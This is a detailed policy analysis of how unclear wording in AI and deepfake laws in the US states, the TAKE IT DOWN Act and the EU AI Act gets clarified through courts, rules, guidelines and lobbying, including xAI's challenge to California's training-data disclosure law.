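The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images without consent. It calls a fake a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person that software created or altered and that a reasonable viewer, looking at it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one. This realism test is similar to Minnesota's, but the Act defines intimate images much more narrowly. They must show exposed private parts or sexual conduct, so the Act does not cover the bikini images, however convincing they are.

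Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and, according to Newsroom America, sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May. The FTC confirms in public guidance, reposted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), that the duty covers deepfakes and copies of the images.

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have warned that platforms will remove lawful material to be safe. Platforms do have an incentive to do so, because leaving up an illegal image risks a penalty, while wrongly removing a lawful one in good faith risks almost nothing. Requests are also easy to make. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* asks for a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief good-faith statement that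 the person did not consent. Playboy can presumably check that statement against its models' signed releases. Most platforms have no records of consent, and their moderators can see whether an image shows nudity but not whether its subject agreed to publication.

Supporters of a short deadline reply that delay does more damage than mistaken removals. RAINN, which runs the national sexual assault hotline, told Minnesota legislators that these images spread quickly and become nearly impossible to remove. A platform can restore a lawful photo it removed by mistake, but it cannot recall a fake that thousands of people have already saved. This is a good argument for removing images quickly when the request is plausible, but it does less to justify denying the poster a way to contest the removal.

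## How much must a company disclose when the statute gives no measure?

A company can obey a disclosure law only by deciding how much to disclose, whereas it can obey a ban by stopping what it is doing. Statutes often give little guidance on the amount. A company that publishes too little risks a lawsuit from the state, but one that publishes too much may give away information that competitors would have paid for, and it can't take that information back.

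### California's "high-level summary"

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), signed in September 2024, applies to generative AI that is "publicly available to Californians for use", according to a court's description quoted in *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post on their websites a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop such systems. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the summary must include 12 listed categories of information, and the law covers any system released since January 2022. The trade publication PPC Land says this includes models no longer in regular use. The only exemptions are for certain security, aviation and military systems.

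The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the law, summarises the categories in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). They include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain personal information or intellectual property, how the developer processed them, and when the developer collected and first used them.

Some of these items are easy to answer fully. A developer knows whether it used synthetic data, and a yes or no is enough. Other items could always be answered in more detail. For example, a company that trained an image model on pictures from the web could describe its sources broadly or list every site.

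| What the company could publish | What an illustrator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Publicly available internet data" | Almost nothing |
| The name of a public web archive and the years of collection | Where to look, and for which years |
| A list of 40,000 websites | Whether the model's data came partly from the illustrator's own site |
| A searchable index of every picture | Whether the company used a particular drawing |

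The first answer barely counts as a summary, and the last seems too detailed to be "high-level". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, an article in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), predicts something like the second. It says that a summary may give an illustrator a source and a collection period to check, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

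Colorado's regulators read "sources" much more strictly in their October draft rules on decision tools, which would make companies identify sources of personal data "by name", down to individual schools and data brokers. Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that the statute lists "types, categories, and sources", and that categories would be pointless if a company had to name every source. But "sources" would likewise add little if categories were enough.

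Developers have had to interpret the requirement themselves. CAIDP lists disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), which also supports the law, reports that xAI has complied. No court has decided how much detail is enough.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's Attorney General on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect and a few months before it sued over Colorado's 2024 act. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. On 16 January it asked for a preliminary injunction. The company made three constitutional arguments:

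- The state takes its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets.
- The law compels speech.
- The law is too vague.

The first and third arguments are hard to reconcile. If a company could satisfy the "high-level summary" requirement with a paragraph, the law doesn't force anyone to reveal a trade secret, and if the requirement clearly calls for enough detail to reveal one, it isn't vague, at least on that point. xAI's best reply is probably that a cautious company has to guess how much to disclose, and if it discloses too much, it permanently loses a secret. In *Grayned*, the Supreme Court worried that unclear laws make people say too little. An unclear duty to disclose can instead make a company say too much, which is a real harm, although the public gets some benefit from the extra information.

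California faces a similar problem. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project argues that the law serves substantial state interests, including preventing child sexual exploitation, because researchers have found abuse images in training datasets. CAIDP argues that nobody can tell whether a developer removed data useful for making chemical or biological weapons unless the developer discloses what it used. A disclosure that says only "publicly available internet data" would not help with either. The more useful the state and its supporters say the law is, the more detail it seems to require, and the stronger xAI's trade secret argument becomes.

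Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March 2026. According to CAIDP, he found that xAI had standing but had not shown it was likely to succeed on any of its three claims. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he wrote that the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find that it had met its burden. That reasoning fits a vagueness claim, because courts usually ask whether a law is unclear on the facts before them. xAI would have had a better claim if it had picked a real dataset, written two plausible summaries of it, and shown that nobody could tell which one the law required.

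Although the court denied xAI a preliminary injunction, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". A preliminary injunction generally requires a likelihood of success, which is a higher standard.

#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 17 March, and the court heard argument on 18 November. It had not published a decision as of 28 November, according to Popular AI.

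Most of the appeal is about free speech. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, and xAI wants strict scrutiny, the test that California's election deepfake law failed. California told the Ninth Circuit that its law advances "an important governmental interest", which is the language of intermediate scrutiny (quoted in Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* suggests that a strict reading of the First Amendment could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, while a win for xAI on its vagueness or property claims would probably threaten few other laws.

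None of the likely outcomes would tell developers what to write. If the judges agree with Bernal, they only have to find that xAI is unlikely to win, which they could do by deciding that the core meaning of "high-level summary" is clear enough, without defining its exact limits. If they accept xAI's free speech argument, the wording may not matter. Only a state court could settle the phrase's meaning authoritatively, and it would need a case about a particular summary.

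xAI's own compliance weakens its vagueness claim somewhat, because it shows that a company could produce something it was willing to publish under the law. But it doesn't show that the summary was good enough.

### Utah's quick repair

In 2024, Utah's legislature passed a law requiring businesses, in some circumstances, to tell customers they were talking to AI. It narrowed those circumstances in 2025 with Senate Bill 226. Colorado needed two years, a task force and a special session to replace its 2024 act.

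Utah had an easier job because the message a business had to disclose fits in a sentence, which left little doubt about its content. The difficult part of such a law is when the business has to disclose it, and legislators can change that without reopening the rest. A "high-level summary" has no equivalent fix, because the whole dispute is about how much detail to include.

An amendment that removes doubt can also reduce disclosure. Utah's legislature could have removed the doubt by requiring disclosure more often, for example in every conversation. It chose to require it less often, so some customers lost a notice that the 2024 law would have given them.

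### The Illinois law that nobody had to test

Since 2020, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has required employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and get their consent. The Act does not define artificial intelligence or set a penalty.

The missing definition matters for simple tools. If a program transcribes an interview and counts how often the applicant mentions "teamwork", it is unclear whether the employer is using AI. It is equally unclear how much the employer must explain. "Our software scores your answers" is an explanation of a sort, and so is a ten-page account of how the software weighs word choice against tone of voice.

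The lack of a penalty probably explains why this uncertainty could last. xAI went to court over AB 2013 because it thought compliance would reveal valuable secrets. An Illinois employer that reads the video law narrowly has much less at stake, so it has little reason to pay lawyers to settle what the law means. An applicant who suspects a violation also has little to gain from going to court.

Illinois eventually defined AI in House Bill 3773, and a court could apply that definition to the video law but wouldn't have to. The newer law has its own notice requirement, so the video law's notice requirement now matters less. But the newer law has no consent requirement, and employers are no more certain which tools need consent under the video law than they were in 2020.

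### Colorado's chatbot reports

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which the legislature passed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that operate chatbots will have to estimate users' ages, tell users they are talking to AI, and have protocols for responding to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. They will also have to send the Attorney General yearly reports, whose content the act only partly specifies.

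Because the act did not require rules, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) relies on its general rulemaking powers, including a power to make rules "as necessary" to implement and clarify this part of the state's consumer protection law. The department's authority looks strongest for the report, because the act mentions the Attorney General's choice of metrics. It is less clear that a general power covers the rest of the draft, and the law firm Seyfarth notes that the rules add obligations as well as clarifying terms.

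The definitions below come from the August draft. The department revised the draft in October, so the final wording may differ.

#### "Repeated or severe crisis indicators"

The act uses this phrase in its suicide and self-harm provisions but does not define it. Under the draft, it means signs of risk that either "recur throughout a user's interactions" or reflect "a heightened level of risk" as assessed with an evidence-based method. The Colorado Department of Law gives examples of such methods, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool.

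This makes "severe" much clearer, because an operator can cite a published scale. But clinicians designed these tools as questions for a person to answer, and a chatbot that only reads what a user writes may not have the answers. The draft also doesn't specify which score counts as "heightened".

"Repeated" is harder to interpret. A user who mentions self-harm in March and again in October has repeated it in the ordinary sense, but it hasn't clearly recurred "throughout" the conversations. On that reading, the draft's definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning. An operator could sensibly treat any second mention as repeated, since the extra effort of responding is small compared with the harm a wrong reading could do.

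#### A continuous interaction

Operators must remind adult users that they are talking to AI at the start of each day's first conversation, whenever users ask, and at least every three hours in a continuous interaction. The draft defines a continuous interaction as a series of exchanges that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses in activity". It can run across several threads or chatbot characters, so an operator can't restart the three-hour period by opening a new window.

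Suppose a user chats from 9:00 to 10:30, stops for lunch, and chats again from 12:00 to 13:30. The lunch break is presumably a temporary pause, so this is one interaction. If the timer keeps running during the break, the reminder is due at 12:00. If the timer counts only time spent chatting, the reminder is due at 13:30, just as the user leaves. The draft doesn't specify which is right.

An operator can avoid the question by keeping a disclaimer on screen at all times, in text at least as large as the largest other text on the interface. This resembles California's rule for parody labels, but it should be less of a burden because "this is AI" is much shorter than California's sentence and doesn't spoil a joke.

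#### What goes in the report

The draft replaces one open-ended line in the statute with a long list. Operators would report, among other things, their size, their users' ages, how often they learned that a minor had seen sexual content, and how many users they referred to crisis services. They would also have to give the total number of conversations, which makes the referral figure meaningful. A service with 500 referrals would have one per 2,000 conversations if it had a million conversations, and one per 100 if it had 50,000.

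Operators must also report what share of their referrals went to users who really were at risk, but this third figure is less helpful because it leaves out at-risk users who were never referred. For example, suppose two chatbots each have 100 users at risk. The first refers only ten people, all of them at risk, so its operator reports 100% even though it missed 90. The second refers 120 people, 90 of them at risk, so its operator reports 75% even though it missed only ten. The draft requires operators to describe how they find and handle missed cases, but lets them choose the metrics.

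The draft also contains a plain mistake. The first report is due by 1 July 2027 but must cover "calendar year 2027", which will be only half over by then.

#### "Technically feasible" and "reasonable"

Operators must take "technically feasible measures" to keep chatbots from showing minors sexual content, and "reasonable measures" to prevent certain other harms. Wilson (2026) reported in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that parents who lobbied for the act argued that these words leave too much up to the technology companies.

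The draft partly addresses this complaint by listing factors the department will consider, such as whether competitors already use a safeguard and whether the operator has tested its own with realistic scenarios. It also lists "choosing not to deploy" the chatbot as an alternative. Read literally, that would remove most of the limit set by "technically feasible", since not releasing a product is always feasible. The department more likely meant it as one consideration among several, but operators can't be sure how much it will count.

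### Speed, cost and certainty

| Law | Who has tried to settle it | Time taken | Who bears the cost | How certain is the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2013 | A federal court, at xAI's request | Almost a year, with no appeal ruling by 28 November 2026 | Both sides in the lawsuit, and developers who must guess meanwhile | Low |
| Utah, 2024 disclosure law | The legislature | About a year | Mostly customers, who get fewer notices | High on the point it changed |
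| Illinois, video interview law | Nobody directly | More than six years | Mostly applicants | Low |
| Colorado, Chatbot Safety Act | The Attorney General, by rule | About three months from passage to a first draft | Operators, who must collect the data | Fairly high for the report, lower for the definitions |

Colorado's route was the fastest and produced the most detail, but nobody has a good estimate of what it will cost. Crenshaw is right to complain that the department published no figures on the cost of complying with its rules for chatbots and decision tools, because operators will have to build systems to count things that many may not count now. State procedure lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of proposed rules, but only within five days of publication, which is short for a draft of this size. The department did limit the cost by letting an operator reuse a report it wrote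 for another jurisdiction, if the two are reasonably similar, and add an appendix with whatever is missing.

Colorado's rules may not stay settled for long either. In October, the parents' group Blue Rising called for a stronger chatbot law next year, with Attorney General Phil Weiser, then the Democratic candidate for governor, standing beside them. Operators could be preparing their first report under the act while legislators debate changing it.

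## How has the European Union clarified its AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to publish guidelines on several of the Act's unclear terms. Like other agency guidance, the guidelines do not bind judges. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it can do so only when a case comes before it. Until then, companies mostly rely on the Commission's interpretation.

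How much weight the Commission's guidelines carry depends on who enforces the rule. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, and it will base its enforcement on its own guidelines, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, so a regulator in Portugal could read a term differently from one in Poland. The Act requires member states to take the guidelines into account when they set penalties, which is a weaker duty than following them.

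### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Illinois's employment law uses the same words about inference.

In the AI Act's definition of an AI system, the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness" could mean that learning after release is optional, or that a system must at least be capable of it. On the second reading, the Act would not cover models that developers freeze before selling them, which would exclude a lot of hiring and lending software. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) adopt the first reading. That is sensible, but it means that no system can fall outside the Act for lacking adaptiveness,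 even though the Commission counts it among the definition's seven elements.

Nearly all the work of excluding ordinary software therefore falls on the word "infers". The Commission leaves out four groups:

- software that only follows instructions people wrote, such as a database query that finds last month's customers;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches possible moves using a fixed scoring method;
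- very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average;
- systems that improve or speed up established mathematical methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods".

The last group causes the most trouble. Logistic regression estimates the probability of an event from a weighted sum of facts. A bank might estimate the chance that a borrower defaults as

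p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.03 × (years in current job).

Someone with three missed payments and ten years in the job has z = 0.1, which gives about a 52% chance of default. Software found the numbers −2, 0.8 and 0.03 by fitting the formula to past loans, so nobody at the bank chose them.

It is unclear whether this scorecard is an AI system. The European Commission writes that such models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". It treats long-established use as a sign of this, and banks have used scorecards like this one for decades. But the Commission also defines basic data processing as software without any "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, and fitting weights to past loans is learning. It also lists supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers, as an AI technique. The sentence about regression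 can also be read as excluding only tools that make a regression run faster, not the regression itself.

The answer matters because the Act treats software that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk. New York City's rule is clearer on this point because it covers a tool if a computer determined the weights.

Another exclusion seems to be a drafting error. The guidelines leave out all systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Taken literally, this wording would exclude a large neural network from the Act if it predicted staff turnover no better than last year's average. The Commission presumably meant to exclude only systems that use simple methods.

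The Commission approved its guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, the month the definition began to apply. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) noted in April that the Commission had still not formally adopted them, and the final version is dated 29 July.

### The exception for tools that do not "materially influence" a decision

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Many systems are high-risk because they serve a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exams, credit, public benefits or asylum. Article 6(3) lets a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Colorado's 2026 law relies on a similar phrase. The exemption applies to systems that meet any of four conditions, such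 as performing "a narrow procedural task", according to the Act as quoted by LexBlog.

The Act is unclear about how the general phrase relates to the four conditions. A tool that plainly has no material influence on a decision but meets none of the conditions would be exempt if the phrase is a test of its own, but high-risk if the phrase only explains why the conditions exist.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on this article (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). The Commission missed the deadline and published a draft on 19 May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter issue *Draft high-risk guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026).

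The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the four conditions for exemption as exhaustive, with no separate assessment of risk. A tool that meets none of them is therefore not exempt, even if it has no material influence on decisions. Under the draft, providers must also read the conditions narrowly, in light of the Act's phrase about material influence. A tool that meets a condition still loses its exemption if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences decisions about individuals.

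| Condition in Article 6(3) | Exempt under the draft | Not exempt under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Doing so while assessing the staff who made them |
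| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. The résumé scorer in the example of Ana and Ben evaluates applicants from their personal data, so in the EU it is almost certainly high-risk whether the score counts for 40%, 33% or 5% of the decision. A careful recruiter would not change that, because in the Commission's view human involvement matters only as evidence that a tool's task is procedural or preparatory. In California, human involvement can take the same scorer outside the privacy rules.

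Software that condenses a benefit claimant's 60-page file into one page for a caseworker is harder to classify. The Act lists turning unstructured data into structured data as a harmless task, which is close to what this tool does. But a caseworker who reads only the summary won't learn what the software left out, and the Commission denies the exemption to a visa tool that filters out or hides documents. Colorado's law excludes tools used solely to summarize, so a company might assume that the EU's does too.

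#### General-purpose chatbots

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act determines from the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. This is hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no single purpose. The European Commission's draft proposes that if a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them.

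Under this reading, a company that sells an assistant "for any office task" and never mentions recruitment may be selling a high-risk system, because ranking CVs is an office task. Under the draft, a high-risk classification is more likely where such uses are feasible and "reasonably foreseeable". But the Act separates intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a provider could argue that the Commission has treated some of that misuse as intended purpose. This argument is reasonable, and the Court might accept it.

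#### A record of who claimed the exemption

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, much as employers in New York City decide whether a score outweighs their other criteria. But a provider in the EU must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can ask for the assessment, customers can look up the entry, and a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules can be fined. A similar record in New York would have helped the Cornell students interpret the missing audits.

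The record is incomplete, though, because a provider registers nothing if it decides that its product is not an AI system or that its use is not on the list.

Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower under the draft than many providers anticipate.

### Who answers for a modified model

The provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, must document it, summarise its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Many companies further train someone else's model, for example on medical notes. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mention that models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". But they set no conditions for when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, as Mondaq's *European Commission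 Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains.

The European Commission published guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the providers' duties began. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), someone who modifies a model may become a provider by making a "significant change" to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most powerful models). The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

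If the original model's training compute is unavailable, fixed thresholds apply instead. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these as a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

These two ways of measuring can give opposite answers. For example, a developer might use 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model without systemic risk, and a hospital software company might use another 10²⁴ to adapt it.

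- If the company knows the original figure, its threshold is a third of 5 × 10²⁴, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴. It is below that, so the test does not make it a provider.
- If the figure is unavailable, the threshold is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The company has used 30 times that amount, so it is presumably a provider.

The work is the same in both cases, and the outcome differs because the original developer shared a number in only one of them. If this company became a provider, its duties would cover only the modification. But a company that passes the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

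It is also unclear how the rules apply to small modifications. Removing a model's safety training may take very little computing power. Someone who used 10²⁰ operations to remove the refusals from a model with systemic risk would be tens of thousands of times below the threshold, but would arguably have changed its systemic risk a great deal, since the model might now explain how to make a weapon. The Commission judges significant changes case by case, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), so a low figure may not be a safe harbour. Computing power is a popular threshold, also used in some US laws, because companies can measure it, but it is a much weaker guide to what a modification does.

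The figures can also change. In a working paper for its 2025 consultation, the Commission suggested 10²² operations as the marker of a general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final figure, set a few months later, was ten times higher.

### Late standards and a new timetable

Companies can use guidelines to determine whether a rule covers their products. To learn how to comply, they would normally use technical standards, which translate a requirement such as accuracy into specific tests. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is also presumed to have complied. The standards for high-risk systems were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

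The European Commission proposed changing the Act on 19 November 2025 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025). Negotiators hoped to agree in late April 2026 but disagreed about which product-safety laws should fall under the Act (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They reached a political agreement on 7 May, twelve days before the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems came out (Finn, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Parliament voted on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the law on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

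| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives its reasons in the recitals. Late standards, late guidance and missing authorities had made compliance more costly than expected, and enforcing the rules before these were in place risked different interpretations in different countries. These are fair points. For example, a company that built its own testing programme in early 2026 might have had to rebuild it once the standards arrived.

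The proposal to delay the high-risk rules came more than two months before the Commission missed its deadline for the guidelines on them, so the missed deadline can't have prompted it. But the missed deadline did make the delay easier to defend, because under the original date companies would have had 75 days between the first draft of the guidelines and the start of the rules.

The case against the delay is stronger than the recitals suggest. Their stated aim is clearer rules "without reducing the level of protection", but someone whom a hiring tool rejects in 2027 has less protection than the original Act provided for. Some of the postponed duties also do not depend on a technical standard. For instance, a public body could assess how a tool affects people's rights without one.

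The delay also permanently exempts more systems. The Act does not apply its high-risk duties to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly, and that cut-off date has moved along with the others. One unit is enough. A vendor that sells a single copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without complying. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 anyway.)

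This makes "significant changes in their designs" one of the more important phrases in the Act. A vendor that rebuilds its model has clearly changed the design, but it is unclear whether retraining the same model every month on new data also counts, even though the model could be scoring people quite differently after two years.

### Wording that legislators changed

The Digital Omnibus also rewrote some unclear terms instead of leaving them to guidelines. AI that serves as a "safety component" of certain regulated products is high-risk, but legislators accepted that the old definition was not clear enough for providers to apply. The new text defines a safety function as preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of people or property. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless a malfunction would endanger health and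 safety.

Software that decides which lift to send to which floor is there for convenience, but it is a safety component if a fault could also make the lift move with its doors open. The exclusion for convenience software is therefore narrower than it looks, like Colorado's 2024 list of excluded technologies. The definition of a safety function is still an improvement, because providers can work out whether it applies to their software.

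The legislators resolved the uncertainty about AI literacy differently, by removing most of the duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but it was unclear what level was sufficient. Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and under the article they need not guarantee "any specific level" for anyone.

The most careful new wording is in a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, which the recitals list as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban therefore does not cover a fake picture of someone in a bikini, though Minnesota's law probably does. Unlike Minnesota's law, the EU ban has an exception for consent. The recitals also say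 the ban does not cover apps for trying on clothes, as long as intimate parts stay covered.

The ban is harder to interpret for general image generators. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce the banned images must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. The recitals are softer and accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. A filter that blocks 99% of 100,000 attempts would still let through 1,000 images, so it might meet the recitals' standard without "reliably" preventing the images.

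## Was the lobbying about unclear wording or about the law's reach?

Companies that lobby against an AI law often call it unclear and ask legislators to fix or delay it. Sometimes unclear wording is the real problem. But a company also doesn't need to interpret a law that no longer covers it, so a request for clarity can be a request for an exemption. The public comments on New York City's draft hiring rules and the changes that business groups proposed to Colorado's 2024 act make it possible to check which was more common.

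### Three explanations for unclear wording

The simplest explanation is that drafters make mistakes, often because they are in a hurry. If so, both sides should ask for roughly the same fix, and legislators should make it quickly, since nobody gains from a mistake.

Legislators who disagree about how far a law should go may also compromise by deliberately choosing a word that each side can read its own way. Defining the word later reopens the original argument, and each side is likely to propose a "clarification" that favours its own position.

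The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave a different explanation, starting with a 1992 article on US civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but left compliance largely undefined, and employers set up equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures as visible signs of compliance. Edelman argued in later work that judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment. If the same thing happens with AI laws, companies would probably ask for freedom to use their own methods and for official recognition of those methods.

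### Comments on New York's draft rules

*Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) collects the responses to the city's December 2022 draft. The table below covers the first 14 submissions in the file, which come from employers' groups, software vendors, auditors, researchers, and worker and civil rights groups. Most letters contain several requests, so the table lists each letter under its main one.

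| Main request | Submissions | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| A broader law | 9 | Center for Democracy & Technology; Data & Society; the workers' law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp; a coalition of local civil rights groups; BABL AI; Credo AI; TruEra; ForHumanity; the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich |
| A narrower law | 2 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce; the payroll company ADP |
| Clearer rules, with no view on what the law should cover | 3 | Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' group; Future of Privacy Forum; the hiring software company retrain.ai |

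The sample was taken in file order, so it is not random, but it matches what happened at the hearing on 23 January 2023. JD Supra (2023) reports that most commentators there opposed the narrower definition of a covered tool, while employers' groups and vendors opposed the stricter rule on independent auditors.

The groups that wanted a broad law mostly preferred vaguer wording. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the department to leave "substantially assist" with its ordinary meaning, or else to cover any output that is an important factor in a decision. BABL AI, which audits algorithms, wrote that further clarification would "unnecessarily narrow the scope". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed the clearest wording, which would have covered very little. It wanted to delete two of the three parts of the department's definition, so that the law would apply only when an employer relied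 on a score alone, and to exclude automated searches of résumés for skills or experience.

Money may have influenced both sides. BABL AI and Credo AI sell audits or compliance software, and ForHumanity asked the department to adopt its own classification scheme. A broader law would bring them customers, and a narrower one would save the Chamber's members money. The three groups' objections were still good ones. The department's test was how much a score contributes to a human decision, and Credo AI pointed out that very few organizations measure this.

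The three submissions seeking only clarity were mostly about how to do an audit. The Institute for Workplace Equality wanted to know how much historical data was enough, whether an employer with plenty of its own data could rely on a vendor's pooled data, and whether auditors could use simulated data. Credo AI, which mainly wanted a broader law, also asked whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A tool and a recruiter might each produce an impact ratio of 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio would be 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66, which fails it.

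Drafters leave gaps like these by accident, and filling them would have hurt neither side much. The department still left several of them to auditors. Since employers and vendors pay the auditors, this is close to the pattern Edelman described. But the department did not let companies define everything. It rejected ADP's argument that a company's own staff often know its systems best and should be able to audit them.

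The September 2022 draft already contained the three-part test, so the comments can't explain how the city's definition became so narrow. The department narrowed it slightly in December by deleting "or modify" from the part about a score that overrules other conclusions. Four of the 14 submissions objected, but the final rule kept the deletion. If lobbying produced the narrow test, as Groves and colleagues concluded, most of that lobbying happened before the department published anything.

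### What Colorado's business groups asked for

On 20 December 2024, business and consumer groups presented rival proposals to Colorado's AI task force. Of the eight documents the Colorado General Assembly lists for the meeting, the most useful here is *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, because it goes through the act clause by clause and gives a reason for each change. This table sorts all 33 of its entries by effect.

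| Effect of the change | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer, with little change in what the act covers | 2 | Defining a developer as a company that develops a *high-risk* system |
| Fewer systems, decisions or companies covered | 8 | Exempting lenders that are subject to a federal credit discrimination law |
| Lighter duties, weaker enforcement or a later start | 21 | Ending the duty to report discrimination to the Attorney General |
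| Disputed or undecided | 2 | "Algorithmic discrimination"; "substantial factor" |
| Broader coverage | 0 | |

In 15 of the 33 entries, the stated reason mentions clarity or vagueness, but only two of those 15 belong in the first row. Someone else might classify a few entries differently. For example, the act required companies to keep records for three years after a system's "final deployment", and the associations objected that companies update software constantly, so nobody can tell which deployment is final. That was a fair complaint about wording, although their fix would also have shortened the retention period. Reclassifying such entries would not change the overall pattern.

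The exemption for lenders is the clearest example of the associations citing clarity as a reason to narrow the act. They wrote that it "provides clarity about inapplicability". It would have, but lending was one of the main things the act was meant to cover.

Another entry replaced "reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination with "known" risks, on the ground that the old phrase was vague. The new word is easier to apply, but it gives companies a reason not to test for discrimination. If two developers sell similar loan software and only one tests it, finding that it rejects too many older applicants, then only that developer has a known risk.

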